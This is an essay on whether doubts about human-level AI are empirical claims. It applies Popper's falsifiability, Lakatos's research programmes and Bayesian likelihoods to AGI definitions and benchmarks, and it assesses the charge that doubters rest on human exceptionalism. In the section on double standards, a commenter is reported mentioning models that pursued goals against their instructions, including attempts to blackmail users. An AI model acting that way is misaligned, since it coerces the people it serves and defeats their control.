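# Are doubts about human-level AI empirical claims?

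## What is doubted, and what makes a doubt empirical

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is an AI system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Doubters deny or seriously question that such a system can exist, that it will come soon, or that it already exists. Their critics often say that the doubt comes from a conviction, which no evidence could change, that humans have some mental quality no machine can have. Many doubters reply that their claim is empirical, meaning that observation can count for or against it, and some have written down what would prove them wrong. Judging between the two sides requires being clear about what "empirical" means and which claim is in doubt, because doubters do not all doubt the same thing.

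### Definitions of AGI

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) adds that many definitions come from the companies that build the models, and that these companies tend to include their own products' strengths in those definitions.

Some definitions are economic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts, includes in this group the definition in the founding charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The review criticizes the charter's wording for not specifying which tasks count or how many make up "most". Surveys of experts often ask instead about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning systems that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary worker.

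*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". To score AI systems against this definition, the paper divides cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10%, following a model that psychologists developed from a century of intelligence testing. The systems take adapted versions of the tests that psychologists give to people. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but nothing for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and remember them. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a well-known doubter, co-wrote the paper with people who expect AGI fairly soon, so the two sides can at least agree on how to measure it.

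A third approach defines AGI by adaptation. Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, objects that human-level performance is a human-centred standard and hard to measure. Bennett prefers to call a system an AGI if it adapts at least as generally as a human scientist does, which includes planning and running useful experiments.

The choice of definition matters because the same system can meet one definition and fail another. Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI, and pointed to coding as good as that of the company's top engineers. A model with that skill but no long-term memory would still fall well short of 100% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, who say they are measuring human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris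 and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and sorted systems into narrow and general, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the two-way split and proposed five levels of generality. On a five-level scale, whether a system counts as AGI depends partly on where one draws the line.

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test. A flat denial of such an announcement has the same problem, because if nobody has said what would count as AGI, nobody has said what would make the denial false.

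### Five doubts

The word "doubt" covers at least five claims, each with its own rival.

| Doubt | What the doubter claims | What the rival claims |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | No machine will ever be an AGI | Some machine could be |
| Wrong method | Present methods will not produce AGI | Present methods, with more resources, will |
| Not soon | AGI will not come in the near future | It will |
| Not yet | Today's systems are not AGI | At least one of them is |
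| Only behaviour | A machine may behave intelligently without being intelligent | Behaving intelligently, widely enough, is being intelligent |

All five have defenders. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, hold that AGI is impossible because the mathematics available to science cannot model a system as complex as a human being in its surroundings. Bennett is a "wrong method" doubter, who thinks an artificial scientist will need a fusion of several techniques. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, have instead progressed mostly by getting larger. The experts in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) dispute that AGI has arrived, whereas Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*

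Someone who thinks AGI is impossible must also think that present methods will fail, that AGI is not near and that it is not here. These implications don't hold in reverse. For example, a person can deny that today's systems are AGI and still expect AGI next year. The "only behaviour" doubt differs from the other four because someone who holds it can agree that a machine does every task a human can and still doubt. Much of the disagreement about whether doubters would accept evidence comes from treating the five doubts as one.

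### Falsifiability

The best-known test of whether a claim is empirical comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. He wanted to separate science from everything else, and proposed that a theory is scientific if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* traces the idea to a contrast that struck Popper as a young man in Vienna. Einstein's theory of gravity implied that starlight bends near the sun by an amount that Newton's physics did not allow, and the eclipse observations of 1919 could have refuted it. No observation could have refuted the psychoanalysis of Freud and Adler. In an example retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another dives in to save it. A psychoanalyst can attribute the first act to repression and the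 second to sublimation, so neither could contradict the theory.

Claims about all things of a kind are falsifiable, but claims that something exists somewhere are not. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, though no number of white swans proves it. One unicorn would prove that unicorns exist, but no amount of searching can refute the claim, because there is always somewhere left to look. Scientific laws are claims of the first kind. Popper's example was the conservation of energy, which can be restated as "there is no perpetual motion machine". A single working machine, at a stated place and time, would contradict it.

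"No machine will ever be an AGI" is falsifiable by Popper's criterion because a single AGI would refute it, just as a single perpetual motion machine would refute the law that there can be none. "Some machine, some day, will be an AGI" has the same form as "unicorns exist" and is not falsifiable, since after a hundred years without an AGI its defender can ask for another hundred. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that only the doubters' claims can't be tested against evidence.

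Adding a date makes the prediction falsifiable. "A machine will be an AGI by the end of 2035" will be shown false on the first day of 2036 if there has been no such machine. Bennett makes this point about the view that scale alone will eventually produce intelligence, writing that it will eventually work, "but eventually is doing all the work in that sentence." The word "AGI" by itself is neither falsifiable nor unfalsifiable, because it is a description, and only claims that use it can be true or false.

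The denial's advantage is smaller than it looks. "No machine ever will" rules out only an AGI, so a person who says no more than this cannot be proved wrong until one is built. Failures along the way cannot prove the claim either. After several pages on the faults of benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which developers score AI systems, Landgrebe and Smith warn that these faults do not vindicate their thesis, because the thesis is "modal and universal" while the faults belong to particular tests.

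People must also agree on what would count as a counterexample. Popper required that different observers be able to check a refuting observation, and he compared accepting one to the verdict of a jury, which reaches agreement under a code of rules and may later turn out to be wrong. The criteria for a perpetual motion machine are clear enough, but people judge AGI by several different criteria, so a doubter can accept every fact about a system and still conclude that it is not AGI.

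### Why one test rarely settles it

Suppose the definition is fixed. A single result still seldom refutes a theory, for a reason that the French physicist Pierre Duhem set out early in the twentieth century. A theory predicts nothing on its own. To get a prediction out of it a scientist has to add auxiliary assumptions: that the instruments work, that nothing else is interfering, that the starting conditions are as described. In outline:

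- If the theory and all the auxiliary assumptions are true, then we will observe O.
- We do not observe O.
- So the theory is false, or at least one of the auxiliary assumptions is.

When a prediction fails, scientists cannot tell by logic alone which assumption is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two cases from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, they tried the same move and proposed a planet called Vulcan, but it did not exist, and Mercury's path was unexplained until Einstein's theory. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge, arguing that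 a person can hold on to any belief, whatever happens, by changing enough of the others.

Tests of AI depend heavily on auxiliary assumptions, chiefly that a score measures the ability it is supposed to measure. In February 2026, Landgrebe and Smith report, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model could not solve reliably and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. The same audit found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, presumably because the answers were in their training data. The scores were therefore affected by flawed tests, and perhaps by memorization, as well as by programming ability.

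A model's score also depends on the software that connects it to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that places an AI system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning from one step to the next. If a doubter had bet that no model would pass 90%, the result would have depended on which setup the bet allowed.

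Eric Holloway, an engineer, argues that the human mind is not a computer program, but his argument depends heavily on one auxiliary assumption. His Mind Matters article, *Is True Artificial Intelligence Possible?*, starts from the sound Popperian idea that the theory of "true AI" becomes scientific once we know what would refute it. Mathematicians have proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A being that could do so, a "halting oracle", could not be a program. Holloway then cites an earlier ARC-AGI test, made of visual puzzles, on which people solved about 85% and the best AI 30%. He says that because each puzzle requires the solver to derive a new principle, we can model the solver as a halting oracle, and that people's success therefore "strongly suggests" that the mind is not a program.

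The argument depends almost entirely on the step from "derives a new principle" to "halting oracle", and that step is weak. Finding the rule behind a few coloured grids is far easier than deciding for every possible program whether it halts. If a program does well on such puzzles, Holloway can give up that step and still believe that the mind is not a program. The 30% figure is long out of date, but the higher scores since then count much more against the link between the belief and the test than against the belief itself.

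### Protected cores

Even if a theory's defenders can always blame a failed prediction on something else, Popper thought they could legitimately change an auxiliary assumption only if the change yields new predictions that could fail, as the guess about an eighth planet did. He called a change ad hoc if it only explains the failure away.

Popper's colleague Imre Lakatos developed this into a fuller account in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1969). He argued that we should judge a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme. The theories share a "hard core" of claims that researchers have decided not to give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions that they can change. In lectures, Lakatos used to illustrate this with an invented story about a Newtonian who never blames Newton's theory when a planet strays from its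 predicted path. The Newtonian first proposes that a small unseen planet is pulling on it, and builds a bigger telescope to look. When the telescope shows nothing, the Newtonian proposes that a cloud of dust hides the small planet, and sends up a satellite to look for the cloud. If the satellite finds nothing, the Newtonian may suggest that its instruments were at fault.

Lakatos did not think this disreputable, because the invented Newtonian keeps making new claims about the world that others can check. A programme is progressive if its changes lead to new predictions and at least some of these come true, and degenerating if the changes only catch up with facts that others have found. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* gives the return of Halley's comet, decades later and just where Newton's theory predicted, as an example of progressive success. Persisting with an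 unconfirmed idea can also succeed. Astronomers held to the idea that the earth moves for nearly three centuries before anyone detected the tiny yearly shift in the stars that it implies.

Many doubts about AI have this structure. The core is a general claim about what machines lack, and the belt says where the lack will show. A doubter who keeps the core after one failed prediction is doing what good scientists do, provided that what replaces the prediction can also be tested. Landgrebe and Smith attribute part of the models' high scores to leaked answers. This is more than an excuse because they also predict that models given fresh problems, constantly renewed and kept out of their training data, "will not be able to cope". That prediction can fail, so it is a proper addition to the belt. There is already some evidence against it, since they grant in the same essay that models make measurable,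 if more modest, progress on tests designed to prevent leaks.

Lakatos's standard can rank two research programmes over several years, but it includes no deadline by which a doubter or a believer ought to give up.

### The definition in terms of likelihood

Popper's question has only two answers, refuted or not refuted, and most evidence about AI is less decisive. A definition based on probability suits such evidence better. A claim is empirical if it makes some possible observations more likely than its rival does, so whether they are observed should change one's confidence in it.

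The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favors one hypothesis over a rival. It is the probability of the observation on one hypothesis divided by its probability on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains that evidence affects the comparison only through this ratio. An observation with a probability of 5% on the first hypothesis and 50% on the second therefore favors the second hypothesis exactly as strongly as one with probabilities of 1% and 10%.

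Take a doubt and its rival, say "AGI will not come before 2040" and "AGI will come before 2040", and suppose that somebody gives each a probability of 50%. Let the event be that an AI system proves a certain famous open theorem by a set date. The doubt makes this event unlikely, at 5%, and the rival makes it an even bet, at 50%. The event happens. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities and the subject of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), gives the new probability of the doubt:

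(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.025 ÷ 0.275 ≈ 0.09

The doubt has dropped from 50% to about 9%. If the date passes without a proof, the same rule applies to the probabilities of no proof, 95% and 50%, and the doubt rises to about 66%. If both views had instead given the proof a probability of 50%, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the doubt would stay at 50% whether or not the proof appeared. A doubter who has always expected machines to be brilliant at mathematics and hopeless at running a household is in that position. This doubter is not being evasive in saying that the proof leaves the doubt unchanged, as long as the expectation came before the proof.

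By the same arithmetic, two reasonable people can look at the same event and still disagree. Someone who starts at 90% confidence in the doubt ends at about 47%, while someone who starts at 99% ends at about 91%. A second, equally strong and independent event would bring the more confident doubter to about even odds. Remaining a doubter after one striking result is therefore no sign that the doubt is immune to evidence, though keeping exactly the same confidence after a result one had thought unlikely would be.

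A doubt or belief that nothing could refute can still be empirical in this sense. No observation could refute "some machine, some day, will be an AGI", so the claim isn't empirical by Popper's standard. But a century of stalled research would be more probable if AGI were impossible than if it were possible, so it would lower one's confidence in the claim without bringing it to zero.

The weak point is the source of the 5% and the 50%. "AGI will not come before 2040" does not imply any particular chance that a machine proves a theorem. Some statisticians accept a likelihood only when the hypothesis fixes the number, as "this coin lands heads 65% of the time" does, and by their standard almost nothing in the dispute about AGI qualifies. The doubter has to supply the number, and a number supplied after the event tends to suit the doubter's view. Popper asked scientists to agree beforehand on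 what would count as a refutation, and his request applies just as well to probabilities. Some doubters have committed themselves beforehand by making written bets.

### Commitments that do not come from observation

Beliefs not based on observation also influence doubts about AI. Some are metaphysical, such as the belief that thinking requires an immaterial soul, or the opposite belief that thinking is nothing but computation. People can doubt that human-level AI is possible without believing in a soul. Landgrebe and Smith, for example, call themselves strict materialists and base their argument on mathematics.

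Mathematical commitments are different because they rest on proofs, and no observation will overturn a theorem such as the one about halting programs. But drawing a conclusion about brains or machines from a theorem requires a further premise, that they are the kind of thing the theorem describes, and that premise may be open to observation.

Doubts can also rest on definitions. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, since people differ widely in ability, schooling and access to tools, and that no future engineering will fix this. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that human intelligence is not truly general, so a definition modelled on humans cannot define general intelligence. Both papers object to a term, and both could be entirely right even if machines could do everything that people do. Definitions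 can also be built into claims that look like observations. Bennett says that models which rely on scale struggle with novelty and always will, because novelty is by definition whatever we have few examples of. How badly a model does with few examples can be measured, but the claim that it will always struggle rests partly on the definition.

Doubts can also depend on values. A person who thinks a false announcement of AGI would do more harm than a late one will ask for stronger evidence before accepting that AGI has arrived. Two people can therefore agree on every likelihood and still disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient.

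A doubt can be rational without being empirical. Popper did not think unfalsifiable claims were meaningless or useless, and he allowed that they can become testable. In his telling, Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy yielded no risky predictions at first, but later astronomers found ways to test it. Carrier argues in *Underdetermination as an Epistemological Test Tube* that scientists use non-empirical virtues to choose between theories that fit the same data, and that this is part of what makes science rational. Quine went further and doubted that any belief is true purely by definition. He thought some beliefs, even those of logic, are just the ones we would revise last. If he is right, how non-empirical a commitment is depends on how much it would take for its holder to give it up.

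### Which of the five are empirical

| Doubt | As it stands | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible | Empirical, since one AGI would refute it | An agreed test for AGI, and predictions about lesser feats |
| Wrong method | Partly empirical | A list of what counts as a present method |
| Not soon | Not yet testable | A date and a test |
| Not yet | Not yet testable | A test, but no date |
| Only behaviour | Not empirical where behaviour is the only evidence | Some other observation that would count |

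"Not soon" is the easiest doubt to make empirical. If the doubter names a year and says how people will recognise an AGI, both the doubt and the opposing prediction can turn out to be false. "Not yet" is about the present, so it needs only a test. Someone who says that GPT-5 is not an AGI because it scores 57% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues has made an empirical claim, and could not say the same of a model that scores 100%.

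A single AGI would refute the "wrong method" doubt, as it would the "impossible" doubt, but only if it were built by present methods, and those change a little every year. Bennett already classes o3, an OpenAI model that works through problems in steps, as a hybrid rather than purely a product of scale like its predecessor GPT-3. If a descendant of o3 became an AGI, a doubter could say it proved that scale alone was never enough, while a believer could say it proved that scale had worked. They would have to agree in advance on whether such a system would count as a success for scale.

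The claim that human-level AI is impossible is empirical, but on its own it can be refuted only by observing human-level AI, which may never happen. It gains content only as its defenders say which lesser feats are also impossible, and those added claims can be tested in the meantime.

The remaining doubt is "only behaviour". If intelligent and merely intelligent-seeming machines would act alike in every situation, every test of behaviour has a likelihood ratio of 1, so no score makes the doubt more or less probable. Its defenders can make it empirical by naming something else to examine, such as how a system produces its answers, and saying what they would expect to find there if they were wrong.

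## The charge that doubt rests on belief in human uniqueness

The suspicion that doubters are defending human pride is older than AI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing, a British mathematician and one of the founders of computer science, proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test, the imitation game. In it, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing then answered the objections he expected and, in several cases, suggested why people found them attractive.

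### Turing's explanations of doubt

One theological objection holds that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to men and women but not to animals or machines. Turing accepted none of this, but he tried to reply in theological terms. He argued that an all-powerful God could give a soul to an elephant, presumably along with a better brain, and could do the same for a machine. People who built such a machine would no more usurp God's power than parents do when they have children. Turing also thought theological arguments had a poor record, since people in Galileo's time had quoted the Bible to argue that the earth stands still.

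Turing called another objection "heads in the sand". It holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope that they cannot. People seldom put it so openly, but Turing believed that the feeling affects most people who consider the question, because we like to think that humans are superior to the rest of creation. He expected it to be strong among intellectuals, who value thinking more highly than other people do. He did not think the argument substantial enough to need refuting, and suggested consolation instead.

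Turing thought that most people who appeal to mathematical theorems about the limits of machines would accept his test, the imitation game, as a basis for discussion. He wrote that those who hold the theological or the "heads in the sand" objection "would probably not be interested in any criteria".

Turing explained another group of doubts differently. These were claims that "you will never be able to make one to do X", where X might be to have a sense of humour, fall in love, learn from experience or do something really new. He wrote that people usually offer no support for such claims, and he attributed them to induction, the habit of generalising from observed cases. Someone who has seen thousands of machines, all ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for any other, naturally concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing compared this to English children who decide that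 everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. He argued that many of the limits people had noticed came from the very small storage capacity of the machines they had met.

If Turing was right about this, "no machine will ever do X" is a poorly supported empirical claim, because it generalizes from machines with little storage to all machines. Someone who doubts because of the machines they have seen should begin to reconsider when they see one that does X or comes close, while someone who doubts from fear or faith may not. Both can make the same claim, so nobody can tell from the claim alone why a person doubts.

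### The charge today

In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that the LLMs of the time were the first true examples of AGI. They compared the models with ENIAC, the 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer, although later computers are far faster and more reliable. The models also had many flaws, but they could discuss almost any topic, perform tasks their designers had never thought of, and pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request.

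Most commentators were reluctant to call this AGI, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave four explanations:

- a healthy scepticism about the tests
- an ideological commitment to some other theory of AI, such as the theory that intelligence requires explicit symbols and rules of logic
- a devotion to human, or biological, exceptionalism
- a concern about the economic consequences

They accuse the exceptionalists of ignoring evidence. They write that sceptics who remain unmoved by test results "may be unwilling to accept any empirical evidence of AGI", and that the reason can be a desire to keep something special about the human spirit. They call it arbitrary to claim in advance that nonbiological systems cannot be intelligent, and say the claim is rooted in "untestable spiritual beliefs".

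They do not make this charge against every doubter. They divide criticisms of AI into the prescriptive and the empirical. A prescriptive critic holds that a system must pass the test and also work in a certain way. An empirical critic thinks that a given method will not succeed, and a system that uses the method and passes a well-constructed test proves that critic wrong. So a follower of the symbolic theory who predicts that LLMs will fail at reasoning is making an empirical criticism, whatever ideology lies behind it. Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, commented that scepticism about the tests was the only good objection on the list and that the other three were straw men. He conceded that most objections to today's generative AI fall under those three headings.

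In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) review the views of people who doubt that AI is dangerous, including those who doubt that anyone will ever build an AGI. They charge more bluntly that people in the second group are often defending "the baseless claim of the uniqueness of human ability". They coin the term "negative anthropocentricism" for the assumption that certain qualities belong to humans alone, so that a machine not made of carbon could never have them. One writer they quote claims that only people have curiosity, imagination, wisdom and humour.

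Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy are less settled about sceptics' motives than this language suggests. They first promise to "implicitly reveal the motivations of these critics", but later say they cannot in good faith comment on whether a sceptic has a hidden agenda. Their objection to the uniqueness claim is also milder than the word "baseless" implies. They say it is far too early to make the claim with confidence, which treats it as something evidence could one day support.

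The most prominent version of the charge is the essay that Chen and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026. The four authors work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. They begin from how people judge one another. We do not look inside other people's heads to verify that they understand. We infer it from what they say and how they solve problems, and the authors want the same method for machines. According to Johnson, who wrote the University of California's account of the essay, they arrange the evidence in three tiers:

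- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation
- **Expert level:** gold medals at olympiads, problem solving at the level of a PhD in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few people ever make

In February 2026, Chen and colleagues counted the first two tiers as met. On conversation, they could cite a 2025 Turing test by colleagues at the University of California San Diego, in which interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. Chen and colleagues conclude that if individual humans have general intelligence, current LLMs do too, and they note that we credit people with it on much weaker evidence.

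They then answer a series of objections, mostly by pointing to a person or an imaginary being that has the same shortcoming and is still intelligent.

| Objection to LLMs | Reply by Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| They have no body | We would call an alien intelligent if it spoke to us only by radio, and Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech |
| They have no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi, understood as a source of accurate answers, spoke only when asked |
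| They state falsehoods with confidence | People have false memories and cognitive biases, and often assert them confidently |
| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a single year |

In their reply about bodies, Chen and colleagues accuse critics of anthropocentric bias, which means judging a machine by a standard that fits humans but is not needed for the ability in question. They say that critics seem to use this standard only against AI. Mikhail Belkin, one of the four, told Johnson that the topic is emotionally charged "because it challenges human exceptionalism". The essay ends by placing LLMs in a series with Copernicus, who moved humans from the centre of the cosmos, and Darwin, who took away their privileged place in nature. Johnson also borrows Turing's phrase "heads in the sand" for people who deny the possibility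 of human-level AI because they fear social upheaval.

These authors share an argument, though none of them sets it out in this form and some are more cautious than it is:

1. Doubters demand of machines what they do not demand of people.
2. No evidence justifies the difference.
3. A belief in human uniqueness best explains it.
4. So the doubt is not empirical.

### Whether doubters use a double standard

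People may have to meet a requirement even if nobody mentions it when judging them. We don't check that a new colleague remembers yesterday, because almost everyone does, but that doesn't make memory unimportant. To show a double standard, a critic has to find a requirement that people could fail and still count as generally intelligent.

Will Conner makes an objection of this kind in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post about the essay published by the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Conner finds it plausible that any generally intelligent system, biological or not, must be able to carry knowledge from one domain to another, form new goals in novel situations and pursue them adaptively. Ordinary people do all of this, so the requirement is the same for them as for machines. Chen and colleagues admit that present-day LLMs do not form independent goals, but reply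 that intelligence does not require autonomy. Conner objects that this reply mostly asserts the point in dispute. The oracle example helps only if we already agree that something that never acts on its own could be *generally* intelligent, not just intelligent.

A machine could also meet the demand for agency. Another commenter on the post, Andrew, mentions cases in which models appeared to pursue their own goals against instructions, for example by trying to blackmail users, and asks why these are not plausible examples of agency. A third commenter replies that a chatbot that writes about wanting freedom has only produced text about wanting freedom. They could settle at least part of this disagreement by looking at what the models did.

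Conner thinks it is unfair to call the demand for embodiment anthropocentric. As far as Conner knows, no serious expert requires a *human* body, and many accept that some molluscs are intelligent. The usual reason for requiring a body is that general intelligence involves receiving feedback from an environment and adapting to it. Hawking is a poor counterexample because he had a body, lived in an environment and pursued his own goals. His case shows that a mind can function with very little movement. The alien and the brain in a vat come closer to having no body, but they are imaginary, and what people would say about them is evidence about how we use the word "intelligent".

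Daniel Story, also commenting on Daily Nous, finds an inconsistency in the essay. Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Some of those tasks involve controlling a body or dealing with the physical world. When critics point this out, Chen and colleagues call the objection anthropocentric, although their own definition is based on human abilities. Story concludes that a disembodied alien might well be intelligent and still not be an AGI by that definition.

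Chen and colleagues partly answer this by saying that they refine the concept by considering a range of cases, "from Einstein to aliens to oracles", without stipulating a definition, so the human tasks are only a starting point. They could also say that motor control is not a cognitive task, or that "almost all" allows for a few gaps. But each of these answers is a decision about the concept, and a doubter who decides differently has not ignored any evidence. On this point the two sides disagree about what AGI means, and neither has shown that the other is biased.

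Some doubters do use a double standard. Eddy Keming Chen, the essay's lead author, says people commonly suppose that an AGI must know everything and solve every problem, which no human can do. It is also a double standard to refuse to call a model intelligent because it sometimes gets things wrong or hasn't made a revolutionary discovery, unless we judge people the same way. However, a doubter may have a reason to compare machines with the best of humanity. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) argue that the issue is what human intelligence is capable of, and they note that researchers studying animals take a similar approach. That is a reason to ask whether any AI system can do what the best people do, but it doesn't justify demanding that every system do so.

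So the first premise is true of some doubters and some requirements. It is false of agency and embodiment, the requirements Chen and colleagues spend the most effort on, unless one assumes that these have nothing to do with general intelligence.

### Evidence for treating machines differently

People who judge machines by a different standard may have evidence for doing so. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig give an example themselves. When a person passes a well-constructed law or medical exam, we assume that they can also answer related questions, handle related tasks and do whatever else people can generally do. But developers often tune a model narrowly to the types of question on the exam, so a pass is weaker evidence of the model's wider abilities than of a person's.

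Likelihood ratios show how large the difference can be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a broadly competent person has a 90% chance of passing the exam and anyone else has a 5% chance. The ratio is 18, so a pass should raise an examiner's confidence in the person's competence from 50% to about 95%. Now suppose that a model tuned to the exam has a 90% chance of passing if it is broadly competent and a 60% chance if it is not. The ratio is 1.5, so a pass should raise the examiner's confidence from 50% to only 60%. The examiner rightly reaches different verdicts by applying the same rule to both candidates, without relying on any belief about the human spirit.

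There are other reasons to expect a given performance to be weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a model. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which LLMs fall short of people in robustness, abstraction and transfer (using knowledge in a new setting). It also cites cases where a model failed at a task even though it had already encoded the necessary information. The paper attributes part of the difference to how each learns. Humans develop by interacting physically with the world and taking part in shared practices, while text-based models learn from the writing those practices leave behind. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in another comment on the *Nature* essay, holds more generally that how a system produced an answer is relevant to whether the answer shows intelligence.

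Some of these differences support the doubter's case better than others. Elisa Freschi, commenting on the same post, objects to two of the replies in the essay. She says that LLMs' "hallucinations" are unlike human false memories, because LLMs can make kinds of mistakes that no person would. She also thinks the enormous gap in data shows that babies recognise patterns, whereas LLMs learn through sheer volume. David Duffy replies that an LLM resembles a person with certain neurological deficits, such as an inability to recall earlier conversations, and that people with such deficits still have general intelligence.

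Freschi is right that the comparison with human error is too quick, because it matters which mistakes a system makes and whether anyone can predict them, as well as how many there are. Her conclusion about patterns does not follow so easily, because a learner might need a great deal of data and still acquire the pattern. Testing it on cases that differ from those in the data would show whether it has. If it does as well as people on those cases, the difference in learning is no longer a reason to expect worse performance, though it may remain interesting for other reasons.

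Some doubters rely on arguments that lack this kind of support. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) grants that there are good reasons to be sceptical about apparent understanding in LLMs, but argues that many strongly anti-anthropomorphic views rest on misconceptions about human cognition and AI. The paper describes a prevalent belief among researchers that LLMs are so different from people that attributing any human property to them would be misguided. It also remarks that evolution's basic objectives are as simple as staying alive and reproducing. Those objectives produced human minds, which counts against the common argument that a system trained merely to predict the next word cannot have learned anything deeper.

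*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues that people who announce that current LLMs are already AGI mistake broad task performance or fluent style for proof of human-like understanding. It also argues that next-word prediction and the lack of a body do not prove that a model has no access to meaning. The paper holds that current models have substantial functional understanding in bounded domains, but lack the embodiment, continual learning and stable internal state that human-like understanding would need. This doubt about AGI includes definite claims about what the models can and cannot do.

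The second premise is therefore too strong. Evidence has supported judging a model's performance more cautiously than a person's, although it does not support every conclusion that doubters draw from it. Such evidence can also go out of date. If testers use questions that no developer could have prepared the model for, a pass becomes more informative, and doubters whose caution came from the old tests should be somewhat less cautious.

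### Other explanations

The third premise is that a belief in human uniqueness best explains the doubt. Some doubters hold this belief openly. Catholic Culture's *Human reality remains* states that machines cannot possess intelligence because it is "a spiritual property" that nobody can manufacture and install. Catholic Answers' *Can AI Become Just Like Man* argues, drawing on the philosopher Edward Feser, that anything purely physical is open to endlessly many interpretations and never has one exact meaning by itself. It concludes that understanding, which does involve exact meanings, must be immaterial, and that no amount of correct symbol manipulation could produce it.

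Within days of the *Nature* essay, Feser (2026) replied in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*. He distinguishes the metaphysical question of what it would be for a machine to have intelligence from the epistemological question of how we could find out whether it does, and he says that we must address both before we can establish anything. Doubters of this kind could readily accept that their view does not rest on test scores, because they have offered a philosophical argument, which a critic has to answer with another. *God, souls, and Turing* even argues that the theological objection is much stronger than Turing and later writers supposed. But Turing's reply still has some force against the bare appeal to a soul. Even if people cannot manufacture intelligence, a believer would have to explain why God could not give it to something that people had built.

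Many other doubters do not fit this description:

- **Materialists.** Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists and argue from mathematics.
- **Psychology.** Pothos and Widdows find it untenable that human intelligence differs in kind from that of many animals. They nevertheless think that intelligence requires a body and self-awareness, and that training bigger and better chatbots will probably not lead to true AGI.
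- **Robotics.** Brown University's *Elephants Don’t Write Sonnets* (2026), by a robotics group, argues that LLMs lack something profound despite their fluency. The title is a reminder that an animal can be intelligent without writing anything.
- **Engineering.** *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems that researchers would have to solve first, among them continual learning, data efficiency and reliability.
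- **The concept itself.** The philosopher who wrote *Turing cycles* in reply to the *Nature* essay describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so that the answer to the essay's question is yes in one sense and no in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that AI is likely to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that a single scale cannot capture.

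Richard Sutton and Yann LeCun, two prominent AI researchers who are among the best-known critics of LLMs, have each proposed a different route to AGI and are trying to build it. This suggests that they don't think only humans can have general intelligence.

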